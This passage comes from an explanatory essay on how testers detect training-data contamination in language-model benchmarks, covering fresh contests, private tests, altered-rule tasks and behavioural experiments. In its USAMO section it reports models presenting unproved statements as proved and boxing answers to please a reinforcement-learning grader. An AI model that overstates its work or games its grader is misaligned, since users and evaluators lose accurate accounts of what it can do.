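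A third possibility is that the model was trained on the test task, as GPT-4 was for GSM8K. Comparing scores on old and new questions can't detect this, because the training helps equally with both when they are of the same kind. If a model's score doesn't drop, that shows the score holds for new questions of that kind, but not how the model became able to answer them.

### Sorting problems by release date

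Testers don't have to write their own problems if they use websites that regularly publish new ones. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Horace He reported on Twitter that the model had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger study of this kind in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They tested GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its training cutoff of September 2021 and 1,378 from after it. A difference between the two scores might reflect harder problems, so they instead counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how often GPT-4 might have seen it. They then tested whether this count predicted GPT-4's success on the problem.

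Among problems of equal difficulty published before GPT-4's training cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub count raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. For problems published after the cutoff, the effect was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.4% either way. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was exposed to the older problems in training, because a general rise in difficulty would not explain why it did better on widely copied problems only when they were old. The effect is small, though, and the researchers acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could have influenced both exposure and success. GPT-4 had also trained on a little material from after its official cutoff.

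They repeated the study on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. GPT-4 had to give the final answer without running any code. It solved none of the 73 puzzles published after the cutoff. For earlier puzzles, a one-unit increase in the GitHub count raised the odds of success by 47.8%. Recall is the most natural explanation for many of those successes, since few people or models could work out such answers without running a program. But for the same reason, failure on the new puzzles is weak evidence about GPT-4's mathematical ability. When other researchers let GPT-5 run code in 2025, it solved 55% of 20 recent Project Euler problems.

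Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a permanent benchmark, *LiveCodeBench*. They collected 511 programming problems that three contest sites had published between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded the date of each. A tester can score a model only on problems newer than its training cutoff, or newer than its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

Several models did much worse on newer problems from the site LeetCode. DeepSeek's base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, around when the model was released. GPT-4o's performance dropped on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its stated cutoff. Codestral, a programming model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

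GPT-4 Turbo is a useful comparison because its training cutoff was April 2023, so every problem in the collection was new to it. Its scores showed no sharp change over the year, so LeetCode's problems did not suddenly become harder in September. The DeepSeek models' scores on AtCoder, another of the sites, were also fairly steady, as expected if the models had trained on LeetCode problems in particular, a possibility DeepSeek's own researchers acknowledged. The score for any single month is rough because there were only 235 LeetCode problems over about a year, but a fall from 60% to almost nothing is too large to be explained by the small samples.

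### Mathematics contests from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics contests provide difficult new questions every year, and their organizers try to avoid problems that resemble old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on each contest within hours or days of its end, before developers have had time to train on the problems.

They also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a qualifying contest for American high-school students, using human results to account for differences in difficulty. If students needed a lower score to reach the top 5% in 2025 than in 2024, the 2025 contest was harder, and a model's score should fall by a similar amount. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would predict, often by 10 to 20 points. For QwQ-Preview-32B, a model from Alibaba, the difference was about 40 points. The differences were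 much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

Human contestants had not memorized AIME 2024 before they took it, so their scores are a cleaner reference than those of most models. But a problem that is hard for students isn't always hard for a language model, which could explain a difference of a few points without any contamination, though almost certainly not a difference of 40. The contrast between AIME and HMMT suggests that the contamination came from the more widely copied contest.

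In a better-known study from March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. The contest requires full proofs. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experienced judges marked each solution out of seven, so the maximum total across the six problems was 42.

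OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.9 points and its more expensive o1-pro averaged 1.2. DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 reached 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models available before the problems came out, with 10.3 points, or about 25%. An updated DeepSeek-R1 later scored 12.6. Almost all the models presented unproved statements as proved, often by checking a pattern in a few small cases and asserting that it always held. Some put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked for none, probably because they were trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that looked for boxed answers.

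The olympiad problems were new, harder than AIME's, and required proofs, so comparing scores on the two can't isolate the effect of exposure or show that the models' excellent AIME scores came from memory. Models also did well on the new problems of AIME 2025. The study gave strong evidence that the models of early 2025 could not write olympiad proofs, but much weaker evidence about why.

Later models beat the result within a year. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the expanded MathArena project, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on USAMO 2026. It also scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT that year, so those contests no longer distinguish the best models. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first AI model to earn a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at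 maths Olympiad*).

| Contest requiring proofs | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% |
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 30% |
| IMO 2025 | GPT-5, best of 32 attempts chosen by the model | 38% |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own entries | 83% each |
| USAMO 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% |
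| IMO 2026 | RedNote's model | 100% |

GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the month after USAMO, so by the strictest standard the contest was not a fresh test for it. GPT-5.4 is older and less likely to have trained on the solutions, and it scored almost as high. The jury of the Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates, also marked a DeepSeek system's proofs in December 2025 and gave it 86%, enough to place among the top three human contestants.

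These results answer the simplest version of the objection, that models recite proofs they saw in training. A model can't recite a proof that nobody had published when its developers trained it, and several models have now written correct proofs for nearly all the new problems in a contest. Their training may still have included many olympiad problems. Much of the rise from 25% to 98% could be due to developers adding proofs to post-training after the failures of 2025, and outsiders can't tell how much.

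### New questions with old equivalents

A new question can still have a semantic duplicate in the training data. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's research tool to search the web for problems like those in the 2025 contests. They found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 in HMMT. Most were among the easier problems, and the researchers judged that these matches had not affected the overall results. But a web search finds only public pages, so a closed-data model's training data may contain more matches than the search found.

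A new question can have a near equivalent in older material without any cheating. School arithmetic and contest mathematics draw on a limited stock of methods, and people who write new problems have learned from the old ones. The problems in GSM1k were deliberately modeled on those in GSM8K. Making new questions more like the old ones makes the comparison of difficulty fairer, but it also makes near equivalents more likely. Very original questions avoid this problem, but then nobody can tell whether a low score came from their novelty or their difficulty.

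Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, extend this worry to questions that have no particular equivalent in the training data. They imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out each step of a fourth problem, while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern to solve its 10,001st. They conclude that testers should examine the steps of a model's reasoning and not just its answers.

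This is an argument, not an experimental finding. One difficulty with it is that a model that reliably solves every new problem of a certain kind has learned something general about that kind, whatever one calls it. The argument is more persuasive against the claim that the model would do equally well on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

Basing questions on recent research makes it less likely that equivalent questions already existed. MathArena's ArXivMath benchmark takes questions from the abstracts of mathematics papers that appeared between January and April 2026. A language model writes the questions and discards any whose answer follows from earlier work, and a person reviews the rest. Models take the test without web search, because the papers contain the answers. GPT-5.5 answered 74% correctly. This score is harder to explain by training on similar questions than a score on school problems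 would be. However, the questions require only a final answer, such as a number or formula, which a model can sometimes guess from a pattern without a proof.

### Tests that stay private

Once a new test's questions are on the web, developers may train their next model on them, and the test then has the same problem as older benchmarks. Some testers therefore keep their questions secret.

Testers cannot keep their questions completely secret, because using a closed model means sending the questions to its provider. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k from the public but had to send all 1,205 problems to several companies. They believed that providers do not usually train on problems sent this way, but held back some extra problems in case they were wrong.

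Private questions can also come in a public format. ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles about grids of coloured squares. Solvers see a few pairs of grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, publishes practice puzzles but keeps the puzzles for its official scores private. In its review of the 2025 results, the foundation reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, although the model had received grids of plain numbers and the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. The model wrote of green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is how ARC's public files encode them.

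The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. The evidence shows that the task was familiar to the model, but not that the model had seen any private puzzle. Familiarity matters more for ARC-AGI than for most benchmarks because ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system copes with something new.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, raised a different problem about who can see the private questions. The research group Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI. When OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024, most people did not know about the funding, or that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was withholding a further set from OpenAI for independent checks.

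Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from private questions without training on them, for instance by using them to choose which version of a model to release. Balunovic and colleagues cite the arrangement as a reason to prefer public contests, where every developer gets the problems at the same time and anyone can check the marking. Secrecy protects a test against accidental leaks from the web, but when a developer has access to the questions, outsiders have to trust its word unless somebody else holds back part of the test.

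### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how a public benchmark can become less useful over time. OpenAI selected its 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench in 2024, after programmers had checked that the tasks were fair. The model has to fix a fault in a real open-source program from a description of it, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. The original repairs are public because the programs are. For over a year, most leading developers quoted their scores on the benchmark when they announced a model.

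In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting these scores, and gave two reasons. It had examined 138 tasks that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that could reject a correct repair. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI had also tested leading models from three companies, including OpenAI itself, and found that each could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the task description for at least some tasks.

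The two faults make each other worse. A model that has never seen a task can write a good repair and fail because it chose a different name for a function, while a model that remembers the original repair will choose the expected name and pass. A higher score on such tasks is a sign of exposure more than of skill, and the effect is strongest near the top of the scale, where most of the unsolved tasks are faulty. OpenAI's findings don't show how many earlier successes came from memory, and most of the tasks that models solved may well have been fair. But the findings do mean that the last few points of improvement on SWE-bench Verified were poor evidence that one model was a better programmer than another.

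## Familiar tasks with changed rules

Once a new test's questions are public, later models may have trained on them, and even a new question may resemble an old one. Altered tests avoid both problems by keeping the reasoning that a familiar task requires but changing one of its rules.

Addition in base 9 is a simple example. In ordinary base-10 numbers, the right-hand column counts ones and the next column counts tens. In base 9, the next column counts nines, and there is no digit 9. To add 45 and 38 in base 9:

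1. Add the right-hand column. 5 + 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine with four left over, so write 4 and carry 1.
2. Add the next column. 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8.

The correct answer is 84. A model that gives 83 has done the base-10 sum, either from memory or by calculating. A model that gives 74 has probably understood the rule but forgotten to carry.

In the earlier formula for the value of a success, a fresh test lowers *e*, the chance of exposure. An altered test instead lowers *r*, the chance that exposure alone produces a correct answer, so it can be useful even when *e* is high. The training data may contain the familiar sum thousands of times, but remembering it leads to the wrong answer. A correct answer is therefore good evidence of ability even if the developer discloses nothing about its data. Wrong answers are much harder to interpret, and most disputes about altered tests concern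 them.

### "Reasoning or Reciting?"

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks and gave the original and altered versions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM 2. They stated the changed rule in the prompt and added a "counterfactual comprehension check", an easier question that a model can answer correctly only if it has understood the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. After 18, the correct answer is 20, but a model still counting in base 10 will answer 19.

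| Familiar task | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Use base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next number |
| Run or write programs in Python, which numbers the items in a list from 0 | Use "ThonPy", which numbers them from 1 | Run very simple programs |
| Decide whether four opening chess moves are legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | Say where the knights and bishops start |
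| Give finger positions for guitar chords | Retune one or two strings | Give the first three notes on each string |
| Write code that draws an object | Draw it rotated or upside down | Also draw a line at the top of the picture |
| Work out positions from compass directions | Swap or rotate the directions | State the new directions |

All four models did substantially worse on most of the altered tasks. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misreading the instructions can't explain most of its losses. Asking the models to think step by step generally helped but did not close the gap. Giving GPT-4 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap, but the improvement was levelling off by 16 examples, the most it was given.

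When asked to turn a picture, GPT-4 drew the line in the right place, which suggests that it understood the instruction, but it left a house and a penguin the right way up. Its attempts to turn a unicorn and a cake were barely recognizable. Only 62% to 75% of GPT-3.5's drawing programs for turned objects were free of syntax errors, compared with 99% for upright ones.

The models' scores followed how common a rule was, not how hard it was, which is good evidence that the models depended on familiarity. The altered tasks may have been harder, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and base 11 needs an extra symbol for ten, but difficulty doesn't explain the pattern across bases. The models did better in base 16 than in base 11, although base 16 needs six extra symbols and differs more from base 10. They also did better in base 8 than in base 9. Programmers use bases 8 and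 16, so both are much more common in text. GPT-4 likewise handled one popular alternative guitar tuning better than the rarer ones.

It is less clear what the models had stored. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of memorization. A model could memorize the answers for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and the training text probably contains only a small fraction of them. GPT-4 more likely had a well-practised method for base 10 that it could not reliably adapt to other bases. This agrees with the study's main conclusion that the models relied partly on narrow procedures that did not transfer.

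Wu and colleagues allow that a model can both reason and recite. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered one too. An ordinary benchmark score was therefore still informative, though it exaggerated how general the ability was.

Another weakness of the study is that it tested no people. The researchers suggest that people might also do worse under time pressure but could adapt if they had long enough, which is plausible for base 9 but less obvious for retuned guitars. A further weakness is that a model can sometimes undo the change. In a logic task, the researchers made the premises false by replacing words, such as "dogs" with "headphones". A model that changes "headphones" back to "dogs" can solve the familiar problem instead. The researchers prevented the equivalent in the drawing task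 by forbidding commands that rotate a picture, but they found no way to prevent it in the logic task, where scores stayed fairly high.

### The dispute over analogical reasoning

The longest argument about altered tests concerns letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell introduced to test computer models of human thought. In one such puzzle, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the solver must change *i j k l* in the same way. The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is *i j k m*.

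In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave GPT-3 a new set of letter-string analogies and compared its answers with those of 57 undergraduates. They also tried three other kinds of analogy, including one they invented for the study, grids of digits with one entry missing. GPT-3 did about as well as people overall and better on the grids. Like people, it did worse as the problems became more complex. In the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, the psychologists credited GPT-3 with "a very general capacity" to recognize and extend patterns without examples.

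Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that nobody could rule out that GPT-3 had trained on letter-string problems. During peer review, Webb and colleagues had acknowledged that it might have trained on other problems of this type, because several web pages discuss them. They had asked GPT-3 whether it knew the problems, but a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence. When Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example of this type of puzzle, it produced some. They recognized that this evidence was only circumstantial, since ChatGPT had trained on more text than GPT-3. They also offered another explanation for why GPT-3, like people, had difficulty with complex problems, which is that the web may contain fewer solutions to problems people find hard.

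They then shuffled the alphabet into a new order, which began *x y l k w b* and included *t n j r q a* a little further on, and printed all 26 letters above each problem. They also made the letter move two places instead of one. In this alphabet, if *x y l k* becomes *x y l b*, then *t n j r* becomes *t n j a*.

GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the altered problems in four of the six categories. In the other two, it only had to delete a repeated letter or put the given letters in order, and it did about as well as on the original problems. By contrast, 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. Webb had predicted that people would also find the altered problems much harder.

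The comparison was not quite equal, because Hodel and West gave the students an extra example to introduce the shuffled alphabet, while GPT-3 received only the alphabet and the problem. Their comprehension check was also weak. It used the same puzzles with the shuffled alphabet but the original one-place steps, and they counted GPT-3 as able to handle the change because it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy in five of the six categories. The shuffled alphabet alone could still have caused a large loss of accuracy.

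Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used a stricter check in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 unfamiliar alphabets, some made of symbols, and asked which item came before or after a given one. They then set letter-string problems and collected 1,876 human answers to the simplest kind. On these, people remained highly accurate with unfamiliar alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Both did poorly on more complex problems even with the ordinary alphabet, so the contrast was smaller.

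This check is better, but it doesn't rule out that a model can find the next letter correctly and still lose its place when it has to do so several times within one problem.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied with a similar argument in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. To solve a problem in a shuffled alphabet, a model must work out the position of each letter, and language models were known to be bad at counting. They therefore tested GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run code. GPT-4 did much worse than people without code, but with code its performance was not significantly different from that of the 196 people they recruited online.

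In one solution, GPT-4 wrote a short program to find the positions of the letters *q a h v* and *q a h m*. The program returned 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, so GPT-4 concluded that the last letter had moved two places and applied this rule to the next string. The researchers had not told it to use code or mentioned that positions mattered.

The error counts that Webb and colleagues report give GPT-4's scores with code. It attempted ten problems in each category at each step length:

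| Category | Correct, one-place steps | Correct, two-place steps | Errors that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 | 0 of 9 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 | 0 of 1 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 | 1 of 2 |
| Correct a letter that is out of place | 0 | 0 | 16 of 20 |
| Put the letters in order | 3 | 3 | 6 of 14 |
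| All categories | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 23 of 50 |

GPT-4 solved 19 of the 20 problems that required moving the last letter forward, a category in which GPT-3 had almost always failed. The altered problems had been public since August 2023, and this version of GPT-4 had a training cutoff of December 2023, so they could have been in its training data. But it did about equally well on problems in a newly shuffled alphabet, so it can't have remembered the answers.

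Many of GPT-4's errors were reasonable because they followed a valid rule other than the intended one. In one problem, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. The two rules give different answers for the next string, and only the intended rule's answer counts as correct. According to Webb and colleagues, 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data fitted another valid rule, compared with 46% of GPT-4's.

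The experiment changed two things at once, so it does not show that counting was the whole problem. GPT-4 without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length first. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. The problems about extending a sequence by two places provide a little direct evidence for the counting explanation. GPT-4 used code to measure the step in only one of the ten, and that was the only one it got right.

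Using code also makes the task more familiar. Once a program has turned the letters into numbers, the model only has to identify the change from 15 to 17. This is a fair method, since a person who runs a finger along the printed alphabet does much the same thing. But it means GPT-4 succeeded by translating an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, which is a narrower ability than reasoning directly in any alphabet.

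Both sides were partly right. GPT-4's results refute the suggestion that language models can solve analogies only when the problems resemble their training data. But the original claim was about GPT-3, and results from a later model with a code tool can't support it. Webb and colleagues also point out that they designed many of their original tests from scratch, including puzzles that apply a letter pattern to words: if *p q r* becomes *p q s*, what should *cold cool warm* become? GPT-3 is unlikely to have seen those exact questions, which is a good reply to the charge of leaked answers. But Hodel and West had also asked about variants of the problems, and nobody could check for those without the training data.

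The human results also conflict. Hodel and West's students did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, while Webb and colleagues' online participants found two-place steps clearly harder than one-place steps. Those participants had seen only an example in the ordinary alphabet and were paid three dollars for a task of up to ten minutes. How far people's scores drop depends on who they are and how the tester prepares them, so human performance is a less stable standard than it seems.

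### Planning problems with disguised names

Testers can also keep the rules and change only the names. Researchers have done this with planning problems, in which a model must find a series of permitted actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, a classic example, a robot hand has to rearrange piles of blocks.

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University disguised the block-stacking problems of Blocksworld by replacing their vocabulary with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up" and "overcome" for "stack". The prompt explained when each action was allowed and what it did, so a solver could work out a plan without knowing that the problem was about blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length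 before answering, solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half of the disguised ones.

In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on problems from a planning competition. When the problems used ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Disguising the names lowered the scores of all three language models, but by less than earlier studies had found for older models.

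This kind of alteration controls unusually well for one aspect of difficulty. The disguised problem has the same solutions as the original, with the same number of steps, and a conventional planner treats the names as arbitrary labels. But meaningful names would help a person a great deal, because anyone who knows what stacking is can see at once that a block can't be moved while another is on top of it. A language model that does worse without such clues is relying on the meanings of the words, which doesn't require remembering any particular plan.

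### Changed programming tasks in MaxxBench

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo applied the method to software development in MaxxBench (2026). They took 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changed the requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many AI agents scored much lower on the changed tasks.

Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 long programming tasks based on real open-source projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to those projects, so unlike SWE-bench's solutions, they were not in the projects' public code. The tests check what the finished program does, not which method the programmer used.

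Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* with two Chinese models:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop (points) | Changed score as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 82% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 81% |

They suggest that leading models may be overfitted to particular benchmarks, meaning that training has fitted the models to those tasks more closely than to programming in general. That may be right, but the replication didn't control for difficulty. If each change gave the model one more thing to get right, and it managed this about 82% of the time regardless of its training, the scores would fall by almost exactly the amounts in the table. Some changes replaced a requirement instead of adding one, so this can't fully explain the drop, but nobody has measured how much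 harder the changed tasks are for a programmer who has seen neither version.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop was only 2.5 points larger than that of DeepSeek's model, even though Kimi had stated hidden rules from another benchmark's tests, which might suggest that it depends much more on familiar tasks. With two attempts at each changed task, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Either both models were about equally overfitted to DeepSWE, or the changes themselves caused most of the drop in both.

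Reference models that predate DeepSWE could help decide between these explanations, as they do for fresh tests. If these models also kept only about 82% of their scores, the explanation would be that the changed tasks are harder.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model may do worse on an altered task for several reasons, and each predicts a different result in a further test:

| Possible reason for the drop | Further test | Expected result if the reason is correct |
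|---|---|---|
| The model misread or ignored the new rule | Ask a simple question about the rule | The model fails this question too |
| The altered task is harder | Give both versions to people, or to models that never met the original | Their scores drop by a similar amount |
| The model lacks a secondary skill, such as counting | Supply that skill, for example through code, and change nothing else | Most of the drop disappears |
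| The model relies on the familiar version | Compare common and rare changes of equal difficulty | It does better with the common changes |

These tests do not always show why a model failed. A model could fail a comprehension check because it relies too heavily on the familiar version to set it aside. Human performance is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since counting to the seventeenth letter of a printed list is trivial for a person but was hard for GPT-4. A failure can also have several causes at once, as was probably the case with letter strings.

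A model's specific wrong answers can reveal more than the size of its drop in score. A model that repeatedly gives the base-10 answer, 83, to the base-9 sum is following the old rule, whereas harder arithmetic would produce a variety of mistakes. Kimi K3.1's behaviour on edited Terminal-Bench tasks was informative because the model kept following a particular rule that its instructions now contradicted. The published scores for MaxxBench's changed tasks don't separate these errors from ordinary failures.

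Even when a drop in performance comes from reliance on the familiar version of a task, it is weak evidence that test questions leaked into the training data. A model that had learned a general method for base 10 from millions of legitimate examples would also do worse in another base. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish memorization, which reproduces text almost exactly and usually fails after more than a small change in wording, from learned associations, which survive rewording but involve no step-by-step search for an answer. Changing the names in a school mathematics problem mainly tests for memorization. Changing a rule can expose either, so a tester needs to try both kinds of change to tell them apart.

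Newer models' scores seem to drop less on some altered tasks. The planning results suggest this, and de Haan and colleagues found that changes to theory-of-mind stories disrupted reasoning models less than earlier models. MaxxBench shows that substantial drops still occurred in 2026, though on much longer and more demanding work than adding two numbers. The tasks differ too much for these scores to be combined into a single trend.

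Repeating the 2023 tests on current models would not settle the matter either, because Wu and colleagues published their tasks and code, and a developer could easily have added base-9 sums or shuffled alphabets to its training data since then. Testers can ensure that a model has not seen a particular alteration by choosing it at random, as Webb and colleagues did with their second alphabet. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to arrange 26 letters, far too many for any training set to cover. A model trained on thousands of shuffled alphabets might still do well on a new one, but only because it had learned to work with unfamiliar alphabets. Its success would be good evidence of that ability, but much weaker evidence that it could adapt to a kind of change it had not been trained on.

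## Studying a closed model by experiment, like an organism

Biologists rarely know a wild animal's life history, and psychologists never have a full record of what their volunteers have read, but both learn a great deal by changing conditions and observing behaviour. Testers apply the same method to a closed model when they change one rule of a familiar task and study the resulting mistakes. They can answer the objection about hidden training data by arguing that they don't need to know a system's whole past to find out what it does.

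### What an experiment can establish without the past

This reply is most convincing for experiments that compare two conditions. Suppose a tester sends a closed model the same job application 2,000 times, with a man's name on a random half and a woman's name on the rest. The model recommends an interview for 70% of the men and 60% of the women. The change of name caused the difference. Training alone can't explain it, because the model had the same training in both conditions, though training may explain why the name matters.

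Models are easier to study than animals in one respect. A rat remembers the first trial when it starts the second, but a model that keeps no memory between conversations starts each one fresh, so researchers can test the same model in every condition.

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed a scientific field on this basis. They were writing before chatbots became popular, about systems such as news rankings, pricing software and self-driving cars. Outsiders can often observe only the inputs and outputs of such a system, and even the full code may not be enough to predict what it will do. They therefore wanted researchers to study machines with the methods of behavioural science, including randomized experiments, and not only with benchmarks. They modelled the field on ethology, the study of animal behaviour.

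Ethology also helps show how far the reply goes. Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of its founders, distinguished four questions about any behaviour. For birdsong, they are what the song is for, how the bird's body produces it, how a young bird comes to sing it, and how it evolved. Experiments on an adult bird with an unknown past can help answer the first two questions but are of little use for the third. To find out whether young birds learn their song, biologists have to control the birds' past, for example by raising chicks where they can't hear adults.

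The claim that a model gained an ability without training for it is about how the ability developed, which is the subject of Tinbergen's third question. The comparison with organisms therefore supports claims about what a closed model does, but not about how it came to do it.

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) argue for studying language models by experiment. They recommend testing a hypothesis that predicts how a model will behave if it has a certain ability and how it will behave if it doesn't, with a control that rules out other explanations for the expected behaviour. Outsiders can run such experiments on closed models. But Hagendorff and colleagues warn that many researchers had copied questions word for word from published psychology studies, so the models may have reproduced familiar text. They recommend using new wording, characters and order, and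 note that tasks generated by a program carry less of this risk.

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, argue that even complete openness would leave the main questions unanswered. They imagine a powerful new model whose training data is public but which nobody can afford to retrain. The data would not explain how the model writes a story. Researchers would first have to describe what the model does, using simple rules that predict its output. For example, researchers noticed that certain language models copy names from the prompt into their answers, which led them to the parts of the network that do the copying.

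Holtzman and colleagues measure the value of such a rule by how much it reduces uncertainty about the output:

information from the rule = *H*(output) − *H*(output | rule's prediction)

*H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A rule that predicts either answer correctly 90% of the time removes about 0.53 bits. This calculation doesn't use the training data, so an outsider can evaluate a rule about a closed model.

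### A game about names

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran an experiment of this kind on groups of models. They wanted to know whether the groups would settle on conventions, which are arbitrary shared habits such as shaking hands. The game works as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a group of 24, all of them copies of the same model.
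2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five rounds with both players' choices and the points.
3. Each agent picks a letter. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to both agents' records and picks another pair.

A pair choosing at random would match one time in ten and lose 35 points on average, so agents have a strong reason to match their partners. But they get no reward for agreement across the whole group and never learn that there is a group. The instructions describe a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2".

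The researchers tested the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three of Meta's Llama models, which have downloadable weights but unpublished training data. Groups of each model eventually agreed on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups agreed by the fifteenth round. One Llama model also reached agreement in groups of 200. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, that model's groups always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred.

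In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents of all four models chose each letter about half the time on their first move, when they had no record to consult. Yet the groups settled on M far more often than on Q. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

They also tested how firmly a group held to its convention by taking a group that had agreed on one letter and adding committed agents, which always played the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention.

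| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The zero for Llama 3.1 means that groups that had agreed on Q abandoned it for M without any committed agents.

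The evidence for collective bias is strong for the Llama models but weak for Claude. Even if both letters were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time.

### The charge of data leakage

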